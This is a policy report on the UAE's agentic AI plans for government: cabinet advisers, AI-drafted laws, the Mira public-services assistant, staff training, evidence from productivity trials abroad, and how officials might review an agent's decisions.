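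Errors here are harder to find than in a tax audit, where someone can check whether the factory had a valid invoice. Nobody can look up whether a ten-year industrial strategy is correct, and by the time an agent's forecast proves wrong, the officials who relied on it may have changed jobs. The track's principle, "human leads, AI enables", leaves the choice to officials. To choose well, they need to see which assumptions the agent made, so that someone who knows the subject can challenge them.

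#### The Cabinet AI Adviser

The Cabinet approved its own AI adviser on 2 September. According to Dubai Media Office, the system consists of 32 specialised AI advisers and also serves Sheikh Mansour's ministerial council. The advisers estimate each proposal's financial, economic, social and environmental effects, compare it with practice abroad and make recommendations. They are also to work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) calls them "assistants", which is closer to the Arabic.

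If a minister proposed doubling the fee for factory licences, one adviser could estimate the revenue, a second the number of small factories that would close, and a third what neighbouring countries charge. Sami Abdelnour, an AI expert interviewed in 24.ae's *32 مساعداً للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم صناعة القرار الحكومي في الإمارات* (2026), said that running such analyses at the same time avoids passing the file from team to team. This could be an improvement, because ministers would learn of the effect on small factories before they vote, when the fee is still easy to change.

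But if the 32 AI advisers share a model, they also share its weaknesses, so ministers shouldn't be much reassured when they all agree. The advisers must base their recommendations on approved inputs and sources. This reduces the risk of invented evidence, but they may miss whatever the officials who chose the sources left out. For example, they could use an economist's paper opposing the fee only if someone had put it on the approved list.

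On the same day, the Cabinet approved a potentially more important measure, a "system to issue Cabinet decisions" with support from agentic AI and the new adviser. Its purpose is continuity and speed. In English, "system" could mean software that issues decisions. The Arabic text that 24.ae used has the word *nizam*, which can also mean a set of rules, so the Cabinet may have approved a procedure for issuing decisions, such as one for urgent matters between meetings. A procedure seems more likely, but neither text makes clear which steps the AI would carry out.

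Abdelnour, who is not an official, said that people remain responsible for checking the inputs and for the final decision. That is a sensible description of how the adviser should work, but it is not binding. The official text refers to analysis, recommendations and follow-up, and gives the adviser no vote.

Following up on decisions could become the most powerful of these tasks. An adviser that asks a ministry every morning why a project is late has some influence over what the ministry does first, even if it can't give orders. Civil servants may treat its questions as coming from the prime minister.

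#### The National AI System

In June 2025, the prime minister announced that the earlier National AI System would become an "advisory member" of the Cabinet, the ministerial council, and all boards of federal entities and government companies, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*.

The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system as a member of those boards in the present tense. How often any board consults it is not public. Its relationship to the Cabinet AI Adviser is also unclear, since both advise the same ministers and the September announcement does not mention the older system. The adviser may be a new version of that system or a second, separate one.

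The boards deserve as much attention as the Cabinet. The Cabinet has a large staff that can check an AI's analysis before a meeting, but the board of a small federal authority may have only a secretary and a few hours a month, so its members are more likely to accept the AI's recommendations.

#### Writing laws with AI

The oldest of these projects concerns legislation. On 14 April 2025 the Cabinet approved an "integrated regulatory intelligence ecosystem", as Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* calls it, and created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run it. The office is part of the Cabinet's General Secretariat, according to the government's legislation website, UAE Legislation.

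The system is meant to connect federal and local laws with court rulings, official procedures and public services in one "legislative map". If the government changed the legal definition of a factory's registered address, the system could find the tax and labour laws that use the same term. People often miss such connections, which can leave two laws in conflict for years. This is probably the best use of AI in the policy programme, because a lawyer can check each suggestion by reading the two laws.

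A government white paper also describes AI-assisted drafting of new laws "for review, within parameters set by humans", according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. After a law takes effect, the system would monitor its results against chosen measures, and officials could respond with guidance or small amendments. Those measures need to be chosen carefully, because a law meant to speed up factory licensing would look successful on speed alone if the ministry stopped checking addresses.

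Legal scholars warned in 2025 that AI may misinterpret legal texts, as Digital Watch's *AI to draft and amend UAE laws* reported. Models have improved a lot since then, but the warning still matters because a badly worded definition in a law affects every factory until someone amends it, whereas a wrong audit affects only one.

The consulting firm PwC is the project's strategic partner and is helping to design the system, according to UAE Legislation. PwC also advises companies on UAE law, so the government needs to make sure that staff working on the system don't share drafts with colleagues who advise companies. In Australia, a PwC partner who was helping the government with tax law shared confidential plans inside the firm, and colleagues used them to win clients.

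#### The claim of 70% faster lawmaking

The project's best-known figure, that AI will make lawmaking up to 70% faster, began as a forecast. Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* attributed it to officials who "project" the gain. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, attributed it to "internal projections", which also included a 50% cut in costs.

About two months later, Middle East AI News' *AI advisors for all UAE government* reported that the system had already proved itself by "accelerating legislative processes by 70 percent". The article cited no law that had passed faster and no comparison with earlier laws. The figure seems to be the earlier forecast, which came to be reported as an achieved result as it was repeated.

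The 70% figure also depends on which part of lawmaking officials measure. Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first-of-its-kind AI regulatory ecosystem* applies it to research, drafting, evaluation and enactment together. If a law takes 300 days, 100 of them for research and drafting, cutting those two stages by 70% would save 70 days, or 23% of the total. Even if research and drafting took no time, the law would still take 200 days, while a 70% cut to the whole process would bring it down to 90 days.

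To get there, people would also have to decide faster. The ministerial council reviews draft laws and advises the Cabinet. The Federal National Council, an advisory assembly that is half elected, then debates them, and the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them through the Federal Supreme Council. Some of the time these steps take is waiting, which better preparation could shorten. During the rest, someone outside the drafting team might notice a mistake. The white paper puts the coherence and clarity of legislation ahead of "faster law".

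## Mira, the planned single assistant for public services

Mira is the assistant through which the government wants to offer all its services. Most residents are much more likely to use it than the AI that advises the Cabinet or helps draft laws. The prime minister presented Mira to about 1,000 federal officials at Expo City Dubai on 23 November 2026. The public cannot use it before March 2027, although headlines described the presentation as a launch.

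### What the government announced

In a post about Mira that Al Bayan printed in full, the prime minister promised a single interface for all government services, an AI assistant on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor. Users would ask for a service in ordinary words, and Mira would carry it out and coordinate with the ministries involved. His examples were a parent asking about a child's progress at a government school, a patient checking appointments, an investor renewing contracts, a pensioner asking about a pension and a citizen renewing a passport.

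Two days later the Cabinet reviewed the launch plan. According to Al Bayan, the prime minister ordered the creation of teams to speed up the work. He also told all federal entities to connect their services to Mira on timetables approved by the Cabinet. The timetables are not public.

The order applies only to federal entities, which could confuse users. The federal identity authority, known as ICP, handles residence visas in most of the country, but Dubai has its own immigration directorate and public hospitals. A patient at a federal hospital in Ajman might therefore find her appointments in Mira, while a patient at a public hospital in Dubai might not, unless the emirates connect their systems too.

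### The first services

On 30 November the government held a workshop to prepare ministries for March. Mohammad Al Gergawi, who runs the Agentic AI Project, told them that the government was moving from developing services to redesigning the whole experience of using them, Al Bayan reported. Emirates247's *UAE's AI-powered government assistant 'Mira'* (2026) announced "priority services" for March in its headline.

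The clearest list of those services dates from a week earlier. Saseendran (2026), in *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027*, reported that assistant minister Mohamed bin Taliah named residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and healthcare. TAG 91.1's *UAE unveils 'Mira', first AI assistant, to speed up government services* gives more detail on the tasks.

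| Area | Announced tasks | Informs or acts? |
|---|---|---|
| Visas and Emirati passports | Helps with renewals | Acts |
| Emirates ID (the identity card) | Answers questions, helps complete documents within 24 hours | Both |
| Schools | Shows test scores and absences, books meetings with teachers | Mostly informs |
| Health | Follows up on appointments and test results | Mostly informs |
| Employers | Helps with work permits, contracts and targets for hiring citizens | Unclear |

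Much of this list involves looking up information, which is a sensible start because many mistakes are easy to correct. If Mira shows the wrong number of school absences, a parent can ask the teacher. But showing a patient's test results to the wrong person would be a serious breach of privacy.

Mira is supposed to cut an Emirati passport renewal from five minutes to two and from four steps to one. An adult's passport lasts ten years, so this would save a citizen three minutes a decade. Mira should be far more useful to people who don't know which ministry to approach.

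The industry minister, Sultan Al Jaber, said that combining 15 services into a single step cuts the time from five days to five minutes and saves employees 14,600 working hours. If that is a yearly figure, it equals about seven full-time jobs. TAG 91.1 does not identify the 15 services or indicate whether anyone measured these savings.

The government aims to offer all its services through Mira by the end of 2027. If that includes all 1,633 digital services it counted in 2025, ministries will have to connect more than five a day from the start of March, although merging services would reduce the number.

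The date is also almost four months before the deadline for the 50% target. If officials count every service available through Mira as converted to agentic AI, they could report close to 100%, even if staff decide each application as they do now.

### A visa renewal, step by step

Suppose an accountant at the factory lives in Sharjah and wants to renew his wife's residence visa. He writes to Mira in Malayalam, a language of southern India, that his wife's visa expires this month. This example simplifies the usual requirements for family visas.

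According to the short official outline in Aletihad, Mira helps users find the right service and complete its steps, including reviewing data, confirming the request and carrying out the transaction, depending on the service. Other details have to be inferred from existing systems and from policies the Cabinet approved in April.

| Step | What Mira would need | Official or inferred? |
|---|---|---|
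| Identify the husband | UAE Pass, perhaps with a face scan | Official that Mira will know the user; method inferred |
| Understand the request | A model that handles Malayalam | Official that people can use their own languages; this language inferred |
| Fetch records | Her visa file, his income, their lease | Official that Mira will use government records; these ones inferred |
| Check the rules | Visa conditions in a form that software can apply | Inferred |
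| Take payment | A saved card or digital wallet | Inferred |
| Submit | Permission to file in ICP's system | Official that Mira will complete transactions; this connection inferred |
| Confirm | Access to the renewed visa record | Official that Mira will supply documents; this record inferred |

#### Identity and language

Users will most likely log in to Mira with UAE Pass, because the Cabinet approved a guide to digital projects in April that encourages ministries to reuse digital identity and digital wallets. ICP also has a facial recognition project for other organisations, according to Emirates247. Visitors have no Emirates ID, so Mira may have to identify them by passport and face.

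A secure login matters more for Mira than for a chatbot, since a thief who got into someone's account could file applications with many ministries. Mira must also check what each user is allowed to do. A husband may renew his wife's visa because he sponsors her, but sponsorship should not let him read her medical results.

Support for many languages could be one of Mira's greatest benefits. Nearly nine in ten UAE residents are foreigners, and many of them read neither Arabic nor English well. TAG 91.1, a radio station for Filipinos, reported that Mira will use "a host of languages", including Tagalog, but the full list is not public. If Mira also accepts speech, it could help people who cannot read.

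#### Records

The April policies matter most when Mira fetches records. According to Dubai Media Office, the digital records policy makes digital records the official source of core data and provides for a guide to them. Suppose the labour ministry's file lists the husband's income as 9,000 dirhams a month, but his wife's old visa file lists 7,000 because he has since had a pay rise. Mira should use the figure in the official record.

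The April policy of collecting data once and sharing it covers local governments and the private sector as well as federal entities. The couple's renewal depends on the local part because their lease is in the records of Sharjah's municipality. If the municipality has not connected its system, Mira will have to ask the husband for a copy of the lease.

Some of this sharing already works. HSE Review's *MoHRE introduces new employment services initiative* describes a package for citizens starting private-sector jobs, which uses real-time data from the labour ministry (MoHRE), ICP, pension funds and health bodies in Abu Dhabi and Dubai. According to MoHRE's own figures, the package cut procedures by 95%. It suggests that federal and local bodies can share records when they have a specific service to build, but Mira needs the same cooperation for hundreds of services.

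Collecting data only once makes mistakes harder to catch, because every ministry repeats whatever is in the single official record. When people enter their details on every form, a wrong birth date in one file eventually conflicts with another file, and somebody notices. Mira should therefore show users the records it relies on and let them ask the responsible body for a correction.

#### Rules, payment and submission

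An ordinary program can check whether a husband earns enough to sponsor his wife, and a language model can explain the result to him in Malayalam. If the rules require a medical test, Mira could book it, but his wife would still have to go to the clinic.

Before Mira takes payment, the husband should see a summary in his own language with his wife's name, the new expiry date and the fee. The official outline mentions "confirming" requests, but it is unclear whether this means the user's approval or a message from Mira. Asking for his approval would be an easy and effective check, since he is more likely than any official to notice if Mira has picked the wrong person's visa.

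After Mira submits the application, ICP has to approve it. The announcements do not make clear whether an official, a fixed-rule program or another agent would do this, although that matters more to the couple than how they apply.

It is also unclear how far Mira will act in the user's interest. According to TAG 91.1, the government promotes it as the first assistant to work "on behalf of every citizen and resident", but the same government owns Mira and decides their applications. Suppose the husband asks Mira whether his wife would lose her visa if he took a pay cut. A lawyer would keep that question confidential, but if ICP could see it, the husband might be wiser not to ask. The government should promise that officials will not use such questions against people, whatever privacy law already requires.

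### What "exclusive" might mean

The headline of Aletihad's report on the Cabinet meeting of 25 November calls Mira the "unified and exclusive" platform for the UAE government's services (*al-muwahhada wal-hasriyya*). The prime minister's posts promise a single interface but do not use the word "exclusive". It could mean three things:

- Mira is the only official AI assistant, and ministries may not build competing ones for the public.
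- Mira replaces the ministries' websites and apps.
- Mira also replaces service counters.

The first meaning would change little for most people. The second is plausible as a long-term aim, because the government wants to save people from searching through different platforms, but it has not announced a date for closing any website or app. The UAE Government's *Government services around the clock* still directs the public to federal entities' own online services and mobile apps.

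Dubai is also expanding its own app, DubaiNow. Hit 96.7's *Over 180 new services to be added to DubaiNow app* reports that the emirate will finish adding the services by the end of February 2027, just before Mira opens. Most are local services, such as those of Dubai's police and transport authority, which the federal order does not cover. But DubaiNow already offers the federal labour ministry's services for domestic workers, according to GDRFA Dubai's *Enhancing Digital Experiences*. If "exclusive" were taken literally, the ministry would have to withdraw those services from the app.

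The third meaning is unlikely, at least for now. When citizens aged 15 or over renew a passport, ICP requires their identity card to include fingerprints and a signature, which it updates at its service centres. A phone could perhaps capture a signature, but ICP would probably still want to take fingerprints in person.

Most likely, Mira will become the main way to access public services, ministries will gradually retire some of their own apps, and fewer service centres will stay open for biometrics and difficult cases. This is a guess, because the government has not explained the word.

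### People who cannot use Mira

The government has not said what will happen to people who have no suitable phone, cannot use Mira in any language they know well, or have a case that it cannot handle. The closest answer comes from two commentators quoted in Al Bayan on 23 November, who do not speak for the government but assume that people will still be able to reach an official. El Sayed Bakhit, a media professor at Zayed University, expected Mira to take pressure off service centres and free staff for complicated cases. Saleh Al Hamouri of the Mohammed bin Rashid School of Government said Mira would not replace employees, who would deal with exceptional cases.

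Few people in the UAE lack a phone. More common problems are likely to be an old phone that cannot run the app, a lost number that locks someone out of UAE Pass, or poor eyesight. ICP already has a package of services for older citizens and people with disabilities who receive social support, but many low-paid foreign workers would not qualify for it.

Many residents pay typing centres, private shops whose clerks fill in government forms. Mira could save them the fee. But some will still ask a clerk for help, and if Mira allows only one login per person, they may hand over their phone and password. A safer design would let users authorise a clerk or relative to handle a single application without giving access to their other records.

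Unusual cases are harder to plan for. Suppose the accountant married in a town whose registry burned down in a war, and he cannot get a marriage certificate. Mira would keep asking for it. He needs an official who can read the conversation, accept other evidence and make an exception. Mira should offer to transfer him after a second failed attempt, and should also give him a phone number and an address.

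France has dealt with this problem for the same kind of application. In 2022 its highest administrative court ruled that the state could make people apply online for residence permits only if it helped those who struggled and offered another way to apply to those who still could not do so online. The UAE could adopt the same rule without delaying Mira, because the service counters already exist.

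Bakhit suggested judging Mira by the time it saves, the steps it removes and the share of transactions completed on the first attempt. These are good measures, but they leave out anyone who gives up before applying. The government could also count abandoned conversations and phone a random sample of the people who abandoned them to find out why.

### Similar assistants elsewhere

Al Gergawi called Mira the first government assistant designed for all citizens and residents, but Ukraine arguably had one earlier. In September 2025 it launched Diia.AI, an assistant on its national services portal that could provide information and issue an income certificate during a chat. At launch, that low-risk document was the only one it could issue.

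Abu Dhabi has a more ambitious system in its TAMM app. In October 2025 the emirate introduced AutoGov, a feature that users can switch on to handle recurring tasks such as licence renewals and bill payments, often without a new request. No error rate for it seems to be public. The emirate is also working with OpenAI to put its rules into a form that AI can read. That project does not carry out transactions, but Mira will need something similar to tell people correctly what a visa requires. Abu Dhabi's goal, according to The National's *UAE to launch new AI-powered government model within two years* (2026), was to become the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027.

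Saudi Arabia plans to launch an assistant for citizens in the first quarter of 2027, at about the same time as Mira, according to *UAE Mira vs Saudi AI Assistant* (2026), a blog post by the software company iFynx. The post's title calls both systems agents, but it is too early to tell whether the Saudi one will complete transactions or mainly answer questions.

The UK has moved more slowly than the UAE and published more about its early results. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an agent for GOV.UK, its main public website. The agent is meant to start by helping jobseekers find work, training and support, so at first it will mostly provide information.

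An earlier British system, GOV.UK Chat, only answered questions. The government tested it with about 1,000 people in late 2023. Nearly 70% found the answers useful, but some answers were made up, and the team concluded that the system was not accurate enough for an official website. Models have improved greatly since then, so Mira should make fewer such mistakes, but it could act on those it does make.

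## Training 80,000 employees, and what staff trials elsewhere measured

When Mira or another agent makes a mistake, a federal employee will often have to notice and correct it. The government plans to train its whole federal workforce, about 80,000 people, in agentic AI, and has started with a small group of instructors. It also expects agents to save those employees a lot of time. The UAE has not published a trial of those savings, so the best evidence comes from abroad, and most of it concerns simpler AI tools.

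### The training programme

The Cabinet approved the programme on 18 May 2026. The prime minister called it the largest in the government's history and said it would include everyone "from ministers and senior executives to new joiners", according to Dubai Media Office. It has five categories of trainees: leaders, technical staff, specialists, general staff and people who will train others. A digital platform that uses agentic AI is to give each employee a learning path suited to their job and current skills.

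Separate training paths make sense because these groups need to know different things. A minister has to recognise when a proposed agent isn't worth building. An engineer has to limit which records an agent can open, and a clerk who renews factory licences has to spot a well-written answer that is wrong.

The main university partner is the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Its courses cover building and managing agents, adopting AI responsibly and applying it to government work, with separate tracks for senior leaders, according to the announcement on Zawya. The announcement also includes a promise to turn all 80,000 employees into "Agentic AI experts". This is unrealistic and unnecessary, since most of them only need to use agents sensibly and check the output.

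### One trainer for every 80 employees

The government is training the trainers first. *Launch of the First Cohort of the Train-the-Trainer Programme for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Federal Authority for Government Human Resources (FAHR), describes a plan for 1,000 Emirati trainers in four cohorts of 250. The first cohort, from 50 federal entities, started in September. Each trainer gets 60 hours of instruction over three months on how to design, build and govern agents, how to teach, and how to manage change.

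Each of 1,000 trainers would have about 80 colleagues to teach. A trainer who gave a 60-hour course to four groups of 20 would spend 240 hours in the classroom, or six weeks of full-time work. Someone with another job could do that, especially if most staff take a shorter course. The schedule is tighter, because if the cohorts run one after another, the last one will finish around September 2027, about seven months before the deadline for the 50% target.

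The only published number for people in training is the 250 who started in September, about 0.3% of the workforce. They should have finished in early December, but there is no public count of employees who have completed any part of the programme. More than 450 people have graduated from a separate national AI course with the University of Birmingham, Middle East AI News reported. Some of them work for private companies, so that number shouldn't be added to the federal total.

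Attendance won't show whether staff can supervise an agent, though it will be easy to count. A better test would give employees 20 decisions from an agent, five of them wrong, and record how many of the five they catch and how many correct decisions they reject.

### The nine training companies

On 27 November, the day of the FedAI announcement, the government named nine companies that will help with the training. Seven are also FedAI partners. The other two are Accenture, a consulting firm based in Ireland, and AI71, an Abu Dhabi company that builds products on the emirate's Falcon models.

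Al Bayan's *الإمارات تطلق شراكات استراتيجية لتدريب 80 ألف موظف في «الذكاء الاصطناعي»* (2026) and Ata mention only courses, labs and workshops, and don't specify what each company will provide. Some of the companies already train government staff in the UAE, which suggests what they may offer. The last column of the table draws on FAHR's list of partners for the trainer programme and on Aletihad (2026), which describes staff training in the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

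| Company | FedAI partner? | Other government training in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Etisalat | Yes | Unknown |
| Inception42 | Yes | Federal trainer programme |
| Presight | Yes | Federal trainer programme |
| AI71 | No | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Yes | Federal trainer programme; AI skills in Abu Dhabi |
| Google Cloud | Yes | Federal trainer programme (as Google) |
| Oracle | Yes | AI and data certificates in Abu Dhabi |
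| Amazon Web Services | Yes | AI and security courses in Abu Dhabi |
| Accenture | No | Unknown |

Seven companies will teach officials whose ministries may buy from them. The companies know their own products best, and an official who will use Microsoft's software every day should probably learn it from Microsoft. But a supplier has little reason to teach officials which tasks need only a fixed checklist instead of an agent, or how to move an agent to a competitor's model. MBZUAI is better placed to teach both, although it isn't entirely neutral because it develops models with G42.

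### What officials have said about jobs

Officials have talked about skills but have published no figures for posts cut, moved or created. Mohammad Al Gergawi, who runs the Agentic AI Project, said in September that the change "begins with people". Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who chairs MBZUAI's board, said its success depends on "human competence, trained minds, sound judgement", but neither statement rules out a smaller workforce.

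If staff work were spread evenly across operations, and agents took over half of the work in half of the operations, they would free a quarter of all staff time. For 80,000 employees, that equals 20,000 full-time jobs. The real figure should be much lower, because many federal employees work in education, health and security, where much of the work is done in classrooms, on wards or on patrol. Ministries could also use the time saved to handle more cases.

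The government will probably cut hiring before it dismisses many people, since it is a major employer of Emirati citizens. Foreign staff are more exposed, because their right to live in the country usually depends on their job. They may also get less of the training. The May announcement covered every employee, but Ata describes the November partnerships as for "Emirati federal government employees".

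Evidence from Denmark suggests that time savings don't quickly turn into job losses. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time, but the study found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the 11 occupations studied. Those workers used the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, however, and an agent that completes whole cases could affect jobs much more.

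FAHR could settle much of this by publishing the number of staff, vacancies and transfers in each occupation every quarter. A total for the whole government would be less useful, because new jobs for engineers could hide the loss of clerical ones.

### Twenty-six minutes a day in Britain

From October to December 2024, about 20,000 employees of 12 British public bodies used Microsoft 365 Copilot in a government trial. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or nearly two weeks a year.

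Twenty-six minutes is about 6% of a British civil servant's working day, a useful gain if it is real. But the figure comes from users' own estimates, and people who like a new tool may overestimate how much it helps them. There was no control group of similar staff without Copilot, and nobody checked whether users finished more work. Even an accurate estimate would not show how they used the time, which came in pieces of two or three minutes.

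The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own pilot more closely. The pilot ran over the same three months with 1,000 licences, most of which went to volunteers and the rest to randomly selected staff. About 300 licence holders agreed to let the evaluators use their data. The evaluators used a survey, diaries, interviews and observed tasks. In August 2025 they reported 72% satisfaction but found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive.

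In the observed tasks, Copilot users summarised reports faster and better than people without it. They also made slides faster, but the slides were worse. They analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately. Licence holders used Copilot only about once per working day on average, so large gains across the whole department are unlikely.

These results are weaker evidence against Copilot than some headlines suggested. Few people took part in the observed tasks, and the evaluators collected little data on productivity because measuring it was not one of their main aims. They could easily have missed a real gain. Both trials also used the late-2024 version of Copilot, which was much less capable than the assistants now on sale.

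### Trials with a comparison group

In a 2025 trial, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, randomly decided whether 16 experienced programmers could use AI for each of 246 tasks. Afterwards the programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer with it. METR has since concluded that newer tools probably do speed programmers up, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust surveys that rely on people's own estimates, which can err in either direction.

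Britain's Department for Work and Pensions made a better comparison in a Copilot evaluation published in early 2026. It asked staff with and without Copilot how long they spent on the same routine tasks, adjusted for differences between the two groups, and estimated that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day. Staff still reported their own times, and the department had not assigned licences at random, so keener employees may have been more likely to have Copilot. But the estimate is not far below the earlier 26 minutes, which suggests that enthusiasm doesn't fully explain that figure.

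A randomised trial in English schools had a clearer result. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that tests teaching methods, reported in 2024 on 259 science teachers in 68 schools. Teachers given ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent 31% less time planning lessons than the control group, saving about 25 minutes a week. Experts who did not know which teachers had used AI saw no difference in the quality of the lesson materials. The 31% applied to only one task in a teacher's week, so it is not directly comparable with the UAE's goal of halving the time that operations take.

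The largest randomised office trial, reported by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), gave Copilot to half of more than 7,000 workers at 66 private companies. Several of the researchers work for Microsoft, but they used computer records rather than workers' recollections. Access to Copilot cut the time spent on email by a little over an hour a week and had no significant effect on time in meetings. The researchers concluded that workers had changed what they could change alone, but not what required colleagues to change too. Changing government procedures depends heavily on that kind of coordination.

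None of these tools was an agent that could handle a case from start to finish, and controlled trials of such agents in public offices are hard to find. One of the closest comparisons comes from recruitment. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs, randomly assigning some to an interview with an AI agent and others to one with a human recruiter. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. Applicants interviewed by the agent were 12% more likely to get an offer and also more likely to still be in the job a month later.

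An agent can evidently do one standard step well when people still make the decision. A job interview is easier to standardise than a tax audit, though, and small errors add up over a long task. Agents could save a ministry far more time than Copilot did, but the time staff spend checking and correcting the agents' work reduces the saving.

### Why saved minutes may not shorten a procedure

All these trials measured individual workers' time. But a file may spend most of its time waiting, perhaps for another ministry to confirm a record or for a committee to meet.

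Take a procedure that lasts ten working days of eight hours and needs two hours of staff work. The other 78 hours are waiting.

| Change | Staff work | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 78 hours | 10 days |
| Staff work halved | 1 hour | 78 hours | 9.9 days |
| Waiting halved | 2 hours | 39 hours | 5.1 days |
| Waiting removed | 2 hours | None | 2 hours |

To halve the total time, the ministry has to cut the waiting. Faster work can sometimes do that, if it happens at the desk where files pile up. For a single desk with files arriving at random, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time a file spends there:

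*W* = 1 / (*c* − *a*)

Here *W* is the average time in days, *c* is the number of files the official can handle in a day, and *a* is the number that arrive in a day. If the official can handle 10 files and 9.5 arrive, the average time is two days. If the official becomes 6% faster, roughly the gain that British staff reported, *c* rises to 10.6 and the average time falls to 0.9 days. If only five files arrive a day, the same gain cuts the average time by about ten minutes.

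A modest tool in the office where applications are delayed can therefore help applicants more than a powerful agent elsewhere. But this works only if officials spend the time they save on the queue and the next office can process the files as fast as they arrive.

Easier applications can also undo the gain. If Mira makes applying so easy that 9.8 files arrive each day instead of 9.5, the average time at the original desk rises from two days to five. Ministries should therefore strengthen their busiest offices before connecting them to Mira.

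### Redesigning the whole procedure

The UAE intends to redesign procedures, not just give each employee an AI assistant. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Brings Together 50 Federal Entities to Advance Agentic AI in Government* reported that entities at the June workshop were asked to find services or processes they could redesign around agentic AI. Abu Dhabi's emirate government has a similar approach called "domain rewiring", which its Department of Government Enablement (DGE, 2026) describes as building processes "from the ground up" with AI at the core.

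This is the right way to reduce waiting. In the factory example, the ministry might now ask the owner for a lease, wait for it, send the change of address to a second office and then start the renewal. If the ministry could fetch the lease itself and one office handled both the address change and the renewal, two of the waits would disappear. The April policy of collecting data once and sharing it should help with this kind of delay.

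According to a paper by Yango Group, a Dubai-based technology company, and the business school INSEAD, the UAE's progress is due more to steady leadership, redesigned procedures and the strategic use of procurement than to access to advanced models. That is plausible, but Middle East AI News' *UAE Cabinet approves first AI government service bundles*, which cites the paper, gives no waiting times from before and after a redesign.

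Such times would be the most useful evidence. Ministries would need to record when an application arrives, when each office receives and finishes it, and when the applicant gets a final answer. If a case has to be reopened because an agent made a mistake, the total should include the time until the applicant gets a corrected answer, so that fast wrong answers don't improve the figures.

A fair comparison also needs offices that have not yet adopted the new procedure. A ministry with 12 branches could choose six at random to start with it and move the others three months later. This would take little extra work, since few ministries can convert every branch on the same day. Comparing the two groups would separate the effect of the agent from that of a quiet season or a rise in staff numbers.

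The ministry could also give a few branches the redesigned procedure without the agent. If fetching the lease automatically and merging two offices cut processing time from ten days to three, and the agent then cut it to two and a half, most of the benefit would have come from the redesign. The ministry could then introduce the simpler procedure everywhere at once and take longer to test the agent.

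## Who answers when an agent gets a decision wrong

Even a well-tested agent will sometimes get a decision wrong, and someone then has to correct it and make up for the harm. The closest thing to an official answer about who does this is the principle "human leads, AI enables", which guided the August workshop for federal policy and strategy officials, according to the Indian news agency ANI's *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (2026). The principle changes little in policymaking, because ministers would vote on a strategy whoever drafted it. It is unclear whether it also applies to a ministry that refuses visas or sends out tax bills.

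In April the prime minister described AI that can "run an independent series of actions without human intervention", according to Dubai Media Office. He was describing what AI models can already do, not committing the government to removing people. But he also gave "autonomous execution and decision-making" as the purpose of the 50% target, and he expected AI to "evaluate results and introduce improvements in real time". An agent that revises its own procedure is hard to supervise, because an official could approve in March how it checks factory addresses and find in June that it checks them differently.

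### What leading could involve

Both statements can be true, depending on what the person in charge does. An official could approve every decision, review some of them, or write the rules and leave the agent to apply them.

In an example with invented figures, agents at a federal body make 10,000 decisions a day and get 2% of them, or 200, wrong. Of the 10,000 decisions, 800 are refusals, and 80 of those are wrong. An official needs five minutes to check a decision, works eight hours a day and never misses an error.

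| What officials do | Decisions checked per day | Officials needed | Errors caught, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every decision | 10,000 | about 104 | 200 |
| Review every refusal | 800 | about 8 | 80 |
| Review one decision in 20 at random | 500 | about 5 | about 10 |
| Only write the rules | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Having staff approve every decision would cancel much of the saving. Reviewing a random sample takes little work, but it misses about 190 wrong decisions a day, or 47,500 in a year of 250 working days.

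Random review is still worth doing because it measures the agent's error rate. A day's sample should contain about ten errors, usually between four and 16. If the error rate doubles, the sample will contain about 20, and officials will probably notice within a day or two. They then have to search the decisions they did not sample for the same fault, because correcting only the errors in the sample would help about 5% of the people affected.

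Reviewing every refusal looks like the best use of a small staff, since a wrong refusal usually hurts the applicant most. But that review would miss the other 120 errors, which are wrong approvals. Most of those cost the government some money, but a few could endanger people, for example if a factory that should have lost its licence keeps storing chemicals next to a school.

If officials only write the rules, they are responsible for the rules, but none of them has looked at the individual case, so the factory owner may be the first person to find out that the agent confused two companies.

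### How carefully people check

Human reviewers miss errors, and they probably miss more when the system is usually right. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), calls this tendency to over-trust a system with a good record "automation bias".

An experiment with radiologists shows how strong automation bias can be. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

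If officials caught errors at those rates, they would stop between 40 and 90 of the 200 wrong decisions among the 10,000 they reviewed. Officials should do better, because comparing a lease with a licence is easier than reading an X-ray. But radiologists in an experiment have more time per image than officials with a long queue have per file.

Evidence from public administration is more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran experiments in the Netherlands with 605 and 904 participants. People were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Officials may therefore approve recommendations too readily whatever their source, and a ministry could have had the same problem when junior staff prepared the files.

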